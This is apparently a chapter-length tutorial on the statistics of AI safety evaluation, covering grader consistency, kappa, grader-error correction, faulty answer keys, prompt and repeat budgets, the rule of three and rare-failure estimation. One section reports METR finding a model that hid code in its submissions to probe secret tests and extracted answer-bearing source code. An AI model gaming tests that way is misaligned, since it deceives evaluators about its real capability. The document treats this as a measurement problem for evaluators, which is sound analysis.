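To find the cause, the evaluator first checks the saved outputs for runs that produced the same text but got different labels. The model did not cause those differences. The evaluator then has the same grader label each saved output several times to measure how often its labels change. A second grader, preferably a model from another company, labels the same outputs. If each grader is consistent but their labels differ, they probably apply the rule differently or one of them makes a systematic error. To find out which, people carefully label a sample without seeing either grader's labels.

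Suppose the grader flagged 15 of the 2,000 replies that the bank saved from its first ten runs of each request. The bank has it label those 15 five more times. It flags nine every time and gives mixed labels to the other six, which two employees then read. Two of the six replies are refusals that repeat the sister's name, so the grader was wrong to flag them. The other four give the balance of a joint account. The bank defines a failure as showing an account detail of "a person other than the logged-in customer", but a joint account belongs to both the customer and someone else. The definition doesn't settle whether these replies are failures, so the bank has to rewrite it and grade all 2,000 replies again.

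Larsen could measure some of the grader's inconsistency without regrading any outputs, because some prompts produced identical text in all five runs at temperature zero. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B. So at least 9 of the 81 Qwen prompts whose labels changed at temperature zero changed only because of the grader. The grader was also much less consistent on Qwen's outputs than on Llama's.

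Repeated grading does not reveal an error that the grader makes every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore had two small models score every response three times, and measured how well the scores matched each other separately from how well they matched human ratings.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest way to compare two graders is percentage agreement, the share of outputs to which both give the same label. It is misleading when most outputs are safe, because two graders that label nearly everything "safe" will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

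κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each grader assigned labels at random, in the same proportions it actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a model and a careful human reviewer each label 100 outputs:

| | Human: unsafe | Human: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 2 | 3 | 5 |
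| Grader: safe | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The grader and the reviewer agree on 94% of the outputs. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.37. The grader missed three of the five unsafe outputs. If it had labelled everything safe, it would have agreed with the reviewer 95% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The gap between agreement and kappa is smaller for Larsen's two graders, who have 89.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.62.

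A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common failures are. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs has a kappa of 0.88 on a sample that is half unsafe, but only 0.30 on a sample that is 0.5% unsafe. An evaluator who checks a grader on a balanced sample should therefore separately report the share of failures it catches (its sensitivity) and the share of safe outputs it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate).

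Disagreement between graders can also point to an unclear criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models as graders on about 350 safety prompts, using six safety criteria instead of a single safe-or-unsafe label. The graders disagreed more on some criteria than on others. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show which grader was right. But if two graders disagree mainly on one criterion, clarifying that criterion is probably a better first step than replacing a grader.

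### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested many evaluators' assumption that a grader at temperature zero always gives the same label to the same text. The test used aisev, an open-source evaluation tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) released in September 2025. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. Items near the boundary between pass and fail changed verdict between identical runs. Disagreement on individual items reached about 50% over 20 runs, close to chance.

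Setting the temperature to zero reduced the changes in verdict but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers under several sampling settings. Even when the software could pick only the most likely token, the verdict changed on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items. The rounding differences described earlier are a likely cause. Seven borderline items are too few to show how many verdicts would change in a full evaluation, where most items are probably clearer. The missing temperature setting is the more useful finding because anyone can make that mistake. Larsen's Claude grader also ran at the provider's default of 1.0.

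Other studies agree that temperature matters, though they differ on how much harm it does. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a grader scored 30 stored responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the responses about equally well at every temperature. The responses were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, also found almost the same mean scores when its grader scored identical outputs three times.

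Grader noise may hardly affect an average but still matter a great deal for a "will not" claim, because that claim depends on every individual output.

The temperature setting is also disappearing. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for that reseller's customers, Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. A script that sets the temperature to zero may therefore run without an error even though the setting has no effect.

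The remaining remedy is to grade each output several times. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that safety graders change their votes even at temperature zero, and recommends repeating the grading and averaging the results for the graders affected. Taking the majority label is reasonable here because every grading of an output is an attempt to find the same correct label. It was wrong for repeated runs of the model under test because each run produces a separate output that may do harm. The study also notes that a changed vote may only mean that the grader judged the options almost equally safe, so outputs with mixed labels are good candidates for human review.

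### Correcting a failure rate for grader errors

If the evaluator knows how often the grader errs, a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can recover the true failure rate. Let π be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate. The rate that the grader reports is

p = π × s + (1 − π) × f

Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs are failures, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the grader catches 45 of the 50 failures and flags 199 of the 9,950 safe outputs. It therefore reports 244 failures, or 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. More than four in five of the flagged outputs are safe.

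Solving the equation for π gives the correction, in the form used by *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026):

π = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.005

This recovers the true 0.5%, but only because the example assumes that the evaluator knows f exactly. The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in f changes the answer completely:

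| False-alarm rate the evaluator assumes | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.06% |
| 2.0% | 0.50% |
| 2.4% | 0.05% |
| 2.5% | Below zero |

An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the evaluator assumes the grader catches 80% of failures instead of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.56%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains. Written for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

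[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m_safe + π² s(1 − s)/m_fail ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of outputs the grader labels, and m_safe and m_fail are the numbers of safe and unsafe outputs that people have labelled to measure its errors. With 10,000 graded outputs, 500 safe outputs labelled by people and 100 unsafe ones, the 95% interval around 0.5% runs from zero to about 1.9%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 500 safe outputs. Letting the grader label another million would hardly narrow it.

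Narrowing the interval to ±0.25 percentage points would require human labels on more than 15,000 safe outputs. Without the grader, people could reach roughly the same precision by labelling about 3,000 of the model's outputs. Lee and colleagues show more generally that whether the corrected estimate is better than one from human labels alone depends on the true rate and the grader's accuracy. Human labels alone give the better estimate when failures are much rarer than false alarms.

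Combining the grader with human review usually works better still. The grader labels all 10,000 outputs, people review the 244 it flags, and they confirm 45 failures. Dividing 45 by the grader's sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 50 failures, or 0.5% of outputs. False alarms no longer affect the estimate, and people label only 244 outputs beyond those used to measure the sensitivity.

The sensitivity is hard to measure because only 5 of the 9,756 unflagged outputs are failures, so a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. The evaluator has to collect failures elsewhere or write them, and written failures may be easier to spot than real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for agents that carry out transactions, describes an extreme case in which the grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch.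 When a grader flags nothing, the correction can't show how many failures it missed, and only independent human labels can put a limit on the true rate.

### Whether the correction carries over to another model

Measuring a grader's errors once and using the result for every model would save a lot of human work. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate remains valid on a different set of outputs if the grader's label depends only on whether the output is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the output.

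Fiedler measured graders with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate and equals 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it graded answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the two values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result that ranked the worse model higher. In simulations with a weak grader and a large gap in J between the two models, correcting the scores also did more harm than leaving them alone.

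These tests graded factual answers, but Larsen found that Claude was less consistent on Qwen's outputs than on Llama's, which is a reason to expect similar differences in safety grading. It is therefore safer to measure the grader's errors again for each model. A high J does not ensure a reliable correction either. The grader in the worked example has a J of 0.88, but its correction was still fragile because failures were so rare.

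Such a grader is far too inaccurate to check the bank's tolerated rate of one leak in 100,000 conversations, because it would raise about 2,000 false alarms for every real leak. The bank can check more directly with a program that compares every name and number in a reply with the customer database and flags any that belong to someone else's account. The program would miss a paraphrase such as "she has a little over four thousand", so the bank still needs a model to look for those leaks, and people to read whatever the program or the model flags.

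### Faulty answer keys

A grading program applies its rule consistently, but the rule may be wrong. τ-bench is a widely used test in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight, and a program checks the result against an answer key. A 2025 review by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

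A wrong answer key makes an agent look worse than it is, and can change how methods rank. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), a GPT-4o agent succeeded in 39.6% of attempts on the full set of airline tasks, and in 49.4% after the researchers removed tasks whose answer keys were wrong. The self-reflection method scored higher than plain function calling on the full set (44.8% to 42.4%), but lower on the corrected set (51.7% to 55.3%).

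Repeating a faulty task does not expose the fault, because an agent that solves it correctly every time is marked wrong every time and so scores as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that removing the faulty tasks improved accuracy for all the agents they tested but did not reliably improve consistency. Measures of confidence improved most noticeably, since an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

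Reading the records of failed runs is a good way to find such errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key for each failed run, and had them decide whether the agent or the test was at fault. The models first checked whether the agent had clearly broken the policy and, if it hadn't, whether it had reasonably followed the customer's instructions.

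That procedure skips runs that passed, so it can't find a task that accepts wrong answers. *Veritas* (2026) looks for such tasks by giving the checking program attempts whose correct verdict is already known. In 24 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of the test, the correct solution changes nothing in the database, so the program can't distinguish it from doing nothing, and an agent that crashed at the start would pass. Repeating the check on the same attempt is also worthwhile, because the verdict changed between repeats on two of 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair.

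An evaluator can check any automatic grader by running the reference solution several times, an agent that does nothing, and a solution with a deliberate mistake. The reference solution should pass every time. *Veritas* reports that it failed in the paper's own set-up on 22 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The paper treats these failures as installation faults, but an evaluator who skipped the check would have blamed the agent.

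### When the scoring rule is in dispute

Even when the labels are accurate, people sometimes disagree about how to count them. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. On one task, for example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

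| How METR counted a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and the resulting 270-hour estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others on software and research tasks.

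Repeating the tasks would narrow the interval under each rule but wouldn't show which rule to use. That depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model cannot complete week-long projects, 11.3 hours is weak support, because a cheating attempt doesn't show what the model could have done honestly. If the claim is that the model stays within its instructions, cheating is itself the failure, and the evaluator should report how often it happens. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the evaluator should publish that wording along with the rate.

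## Choosing how many prompts and repeats to run, and what zero failures shows

Even with an accurate grader, a measured failure rate depends partly on chance. The evaluator might have picked other prompts, and the model might have answered the same prompts differently. Adding prompts reduces both kinds of variation, but repeating the same prompts reduces only the variation in the model's answers.

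### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a large population and runs each one k times. Each prompt has its own failure rate p, which the evaluator can't see directly.

1. A single run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Its variance around the prompt's own rate is p(1 − p).
2. Averaging k independent runs of the prompt divides that variance by k.
3. The rates also differ from prompt to prompt. Let V_between be the variance of p across the population, and V_within the average value of p(1 − p).
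4. One prompt's average score therefore varies around the population's failure rate with variance V_between + V_within/k.
5. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the whole sum by n:

Variance of the mean = V_between / n + V_within / (nk)

The square root of this is the standard error, and the mean plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% interval. The formula is old, but much of its use for language models goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger unseen population.

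Model A from the opening example always fails on the same 5 of 100 prompts, so every p is 0 or 1, V_within is zero, and V_between is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Model B fails 5% of the time on every prompt, so the two values swap. The table adds a third model with the same total variance, split equally between the two kinds, and gives the standard error in percentage points.

| Prompts × runs of each | Model A | Halfway model | Model B |
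|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 × 20 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 500 × 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 × 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Running each prompt 20 times does not reduce the standard error for A. A common mistake is to treat all 2,000 runs as independent results, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points when the correct figure is 2.2. Miller's remedy is to average the runs of each prompt first and then calculate the standard error from the n averages.

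### Spending a test budget

The last three rows of the table all have 2,000 runs, and using more prompts never gives a worse result. If a new prompt costs no more than another run of an old one, an evaluator who wants an average rate for the population should use a new prompt for every run.

New prompts usually do cost more, because somebody has to write them and check them. Let c be the cost of preparing one prompt, measured in runs. The total cost is then n(c + k), and the number of runs per prompt that gives the smallest variance for a fixed cost is

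k = √(c × V_within / V_between)

In Miller's example, prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes V_within twice V_between. If preparing a prompt costs as much as 50 runs, the best k is √100, or 10. If it costs as much as two runs, the best k is 2. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs reduce the variance of the mean by a third and four by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

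The evaluator can estimate both variances from a pilot test with at least two runs per prompt. If a prompt fails f times in k runs, f(k − f) / (k(k − 1)) estimates that prompt's p(1 − p), and the average of these estimates over all prompts estimates V_within. The variance of the prompts' average scores, minus V_within/k, estimates V_between. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, V_between / (V_between + V_within), which is 1 for model A and 0 for model B.

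Measured values tend to lie between these extremes. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, ran four systems five times on each of 213 scenarios and graded every run three times. Differences between scenarios explained 27–31% of the variance in task completion, close to the one third in Miller's example. At 30%, running each scenario five times instead of once reduces the variance of the mean by 56%, and no number of runs could reduce it by more than 70%. Safety tests may well give different values, since many prompts never produce a failure.

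Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove V_within. In his example of true-or-false questions, moving from temperature 1 to zero turns every success rate above one half into 1 and every rate below it into 0. This removes V_within but triples V_between from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run per question is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found much the same pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total hardly differed.

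The rule in favour of new prompts applies to estimating an average over a population. To support a claim that no prompt fails more often than some limit, the evaluator must run each prompt many times, as described earlier.

### A fixed benchmark and the wider population

Whether V_between belongs in the calculation depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. The calculation for benchmark accuracy uses only V_within/(nk), because the choice of questions isn't random, while the calculation for generalized accuracy uses both terms.

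After 20 runs of each prompt, model A's failure rate on its 100 prompts is therefore 5%, with no visible uncertainty. Its estimated failure rate on similar prompts is also 5%, but with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 9%. Both figures are correct, but a safety claim nearly always needs the one for similar prompts.

Confusing benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can cause errors in either direction. According to NIST's overview, *New Report*, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n) is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models also differ significantly on the benchmark but not in generalized accuracy. Wang criticises the opposite error in Terminal-Bench, whose developers based their confidence intervals only on how much the score changed between runs. Those intervals suit a statement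 about the benchmark's fewer than 100 tasks but are too narrow for one about command-line work in general.

Keller and colleagues estimate the two kinds of variation with a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version gives model j a probability p of answering question i correctly, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_j + d_i

a_j is the ability of model j, and d_i is how easy question i is. The method is called "mixed" because it treats each a_j as a fixed unknown number but each d_i as a random draw from a normal distribution. The spread of that distribution shows how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the disagreement between runs of the same question shows how inconsistent the models are.

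They applied the method to 22 models and three benchmarks. The models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Penguins in a Table has word problems about small tables, and Formal Fallacies asks whether arguments are logically valid. When a question was repeated, the models answered more consistently on the table task than on the logic task, but their scores differed more from one table question to another. The table task is thus closer to model A and the logic task to model B. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would mostly need new questions for the table task, while repeats would help more on the logic task.

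The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it makes extra assumptions that an evaluator should check before using it on safety data. For example, a normal distribution describes the d_i badly if 95 prompts in 100 never fail and the other five always do. The evaluator should also consider which questions count as "similar questions". A test built from the most alarming requests on the internet samples only alarming requests, so no statistical model can turn its result into a rate for ordinary customers.

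### Small and nested data sets

Testing an agent on one task can cost hundreds of dollars, so an evaluator may have only a handful of runs for each topic. The data are also nested, with runs grouped within tasks and tasks within topics. The UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a method and software package, for small, nested datasets like these. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

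The main idea is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each topic also uses results from the others. Suppose the results on other topics count for as much as 20 extra runs with one failure. A topic with no failures in 10 runs then gets an estimated failure rate of 1/30, or 3%, instead of zero. A topic with 4 failures in 10 runs gets 5/30, or 17%, instead of 40%. With 40 failures in 100 runs, it would get 34%, because the topic's own data now count for more. HiBayES uses the data to set how much to pool, starting from prior assumptions that the evaluator writes down.

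These assumptions reduce the influence of lucky and unlucky streaks. They help when topics are alike, but they can hide a topic on which the model is unusually dangerous, which may be the one the evaluator is looking for. A claim about the worst topic should therefore be based on enough runs on that topic alone.

The choice of prior also matters more when there are few runs. In the paper's first example, the prior puts most of its probability on success rates between about 10% and 90%. This has little effect there because the data include thousands of answers. In a safety test with 20 runs, the same prior would give almost no probability to a failure rate of one in 1,000, so it would raise the estimated failure rate. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the data, which should reveal this problem.

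They also had to adapt the method to agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail on a given task. They ran several models ten times per task on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, and intermediate success rates were rare. A standard binomial model fitted these results poorly, but a beta-binomial model fitted better because it gives each task its own success probability, drawn from a distribution that can have peaks at both 0 and 1. Safety data with many prompts that never fail and a few that always do would probably need the same change.

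Topics with more questions can also dominate a plain average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over questions gives 78%, whereas HiBayES gives an overall estimate midway between the two scores. Luettgau and colleagues prefer the midpoint. For a failure rate in use, however, either weighting is right only if it matches the mix of requests that users send.

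### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 1,000 harmful prompts, once each. The old version fails on 50 and the new one on 35.

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |
| Old version passes | 5 | 945 |

If the developer treats the two scores as separate experiments, the difference of 1.5 points has a standard error of 0.9 and a 95% interval from −0.3 to 3.3, so the improvement could be due to chance. A paired comparison calculates the difference on each prompt, then averages those differences. The 975 prompts with the same result for both versions then add almost no noise. The standard error falls to 0.5, and the interval narrows to 0.5 to 2.5 points, which excludes zero.

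Miller recommends pairing whenever two models have answered the same questions, because it costs nothing extra. He also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_diff + V_A/k + V_B/k) / δ²

V_diff is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' failure rates, and V_A and V_B are the models' within-prompt variances. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. In the example above, the developer would need about 860 prompts for the paired test, or about 2,800 per version if each version were tested on separate prompts.

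Pairing also makes repeats more useful. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so V_diff can be small even when V_between is large for each model. The remaining variance is then mostly random variation between runs, which repeats reduce. Across many capability tests, Wang found that noise from the answers usually exceeds noise from the choice of questions in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, unpaired single runs can distinguish two models only if their scores differ by at least about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeats lowers that threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

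Two models may differ in safety even when a comparison finds no significant difference. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, and to claim equivalence only if the interval for the difference excludes anything larger. Luettgau and colleagues instead propose calling two models equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. That test seems too easy to pass, since a model with very few runs has a wide interval that may contain almost any other model's interval.

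### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the standard error can't show how uncertain the estimated failure rate is. The estimated rate and variance are both zero, so the formula gives an interval from zero to zero. The evaluator needs an upper bound on the failure rate instead.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

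(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/N, which is known as the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule's formal treatment to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, and with two, to about 6.3/N.

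A test with no failures can rule out high failure rates but does little to distinguish between low ones. Kaur compares how probable such a result is under two possible rates. With 520 prompts, finding no failures is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If a developer claims to have halved a failure rate that was already 0.1%, 520 refusals provide almost no support for the claim.

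### Three thousand clean runs of a hundred prompts

The rule of three is easy to misuse when N counts repeats of the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 prompts 30 times each and sees no failures. Dividing 3 by 3,000 gives 0.1%, which is a valid upper bound on the average failure rate over those 100 prompts. It doesn't bound the failure rate across the wider population of similar prompts, because the test sampled only 100 of them. If about 3% of the prompts in that population failed every time, a sample of 100 would still include none of them once in 20 tests.

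The table gives the 95% upper bounds for three ways to spend 3,000 runs, if none of the runs fails.

| Prompts × runs | Average rate on the tested prompts | Rate of one given tested prompt | Average rate in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 30 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3.0% |
| 300 × 10 | 0.1% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 0.1% |

Repeats do have some value for finding prompts that fail only occasionally. If a prompt fails in 10% of runs, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so 100 prompts run once each without a failure still allow up to about 30% of the population to be prompts like this. Running each prompt 30 times raises the chance to 96%, which lowers the bound to about 3% if there are still no failures.

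To show that it meets its limit of one leak in 100,000 conversations, the bank would need about 300,000 independent conversations without a leak. Running its 200 requests 1,500 times each would be a much easier way to get 300,000 clean results, but it would show only that fewer than about 1.5% of similar requests leak every time.

### Related prompts and trials that test nothing

Results on different prompts can also be correlated. Five paraphrases of one request are likely to pass or fail together, and so are five questions about the same chemical. Miller calculates clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On a mathematics test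 that repeats each question in several languages, clustering nearly doubled the standard error.

This correction requires some failures, because when every prompt passes, the data can't show whether failures would have come in groups. The cautious choice is then to count groups. An evaluator who runs 20 requests in five paraphrases each and sees no failures could report an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate by counting 100 prompts, but should report 13.9% by counting 20 requests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) does this for false alarms by an evaluation system. It found none in 20 components and based its claim on the 13.9% bound. It gives the smaller bound of 5.4%, from a finer division into 54 units, only as a description.

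Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, show how much the choice of unit matters. They checked whether switching off a grading program's internet access would make it reject code that it had previously accepted. It rejected none of 281 pieces of code, which by the rule of three suggests an upper limit of about 1.1% on the rejection rate. But the setting changed nothing for 222 of them, so those could not have failed for the reason under study. Counting only the other 59 gives a limit of 4.95%. Those 59 came from 25 programming tasks, and the limit on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Ding and colleagues wanted to test for a rate of 3%, and concluded that finding no rejections did not rule it out.

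The same problem arises in safety testing when some prompts never reach the part of the system under test. If an input filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests, only the other 20 test whether the model itself refuses.

### Stopping when the results look good

All these bounds assume that the evaluator chose the number of trials without looking at the results. Suppose the claim is a failure rate below 1%, and the plan is to pass the system if 299 prompts produce no failures. A system that fails on exactly 1% of prompts would pass this test 5% of the time, as intended.

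Suppose one prompt fails. One failure in 473 trials also gives a bound of 1%, so the evaluator runs another 174 prompts and passes the system if none of them fails. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the system now has two chances to pass, which raises the probability of wrongly passing it to 7.6%. Starting again with 299 new prompts after every failed test is worse, because it gives the system a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

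An evaluator can plan in advance for a possible second stage. Passing the system after 350 clean trials, or after one failure in 350 followed by 164 clean trials, keeps the chance of a wrong pass at 5%. This plan requires 51 more prompts in the first stage than a single-stage test.

Stopping when the estimate has settled, which Broadwater suggests as a way to save runs, can end testing too early, even though it sounds more neutral. As noted earlier, 50 runs of a prompt often miss a rare failure altogether, and an estimate that has stayed at zero looks settled.

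Writing the rules down in advance also settles what to do with awkward results. Ding and colleagues published their rules before collecting data, including one that invalidated the study if a known correct solution failed its control runs. In a follow-up on 63 further tasks, one such solution failed one of its three runs. They reported the follow-up as inconclusive rather than dropping the task or repeating the run, though either would have been easy to justify afterwards.

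## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in a million, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of producing no harmful answers. Over a billion requests, the same model will give about 1,000. Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of requests a day, so a popular service can reach a billion quickly.

| True failure rate | Chance that 1,000 tests show a failure | Expected failures in 3 million uses | Expected failures in a billion uses | Clean trials needed to support the rate |
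|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 30 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.003 | 1 | 3 billion |

The last column uses the rule of three at 95% confidence and assumes independent trials. If the bank can accept only three leaks in the 3 million conversations its assistant handles each year, its test needs 3 million conversations without a leak.

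A large company could afford the computing for 3 million test conversations. Broadwater's figure of 1,800 tokens per graded response gives 5.4 billion tokens if each conversation has only one response. If each conversation took ten seconds, running a thousand in parallel would take a little over eight hours. Finding 3 million conversations that aren't near-copies of one another is harder, and so is grading them without many false alarms.

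Even a perfect result would leave a lot of doubt. If the bank began by treating every leak rate as equally likely, then after 3 million conversations without a leak, it would have only an even chance of getting through the next 3 million without one.

### Why testing alone was not enough for aircraft

Engineers met this problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

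One way to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in testing is to fix each bug as it appears, track how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

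The other way is to have separate teams each write a version of the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. An engineer who can't assume independence has to measure the rate of shared failures directly, which takes as much testing as before.

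A developer can make the same mistake by assuming that a model and its output filter fail independently. Suppose the model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful output in 1,000. If the failures were independent, only one harmful request in a million would get a harmful answer. But a wording that causes the model to fail may also cause the filter to fail. In a test of 100,000 harmful requests, the model would comply with about 100. If the filter caught all 100, the evaluator could say only that the filter misses fewer than 3% of such outputs, which puts the combined failure rate below 3 in 100,000. The rule of three gives the same bound for any 100,000 trials without a failure, so examining the two layers separately does not tighten the bound.

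Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, also argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Littlewood argues more generally in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

### Targets in aviation and industry

IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, even though another part of it recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

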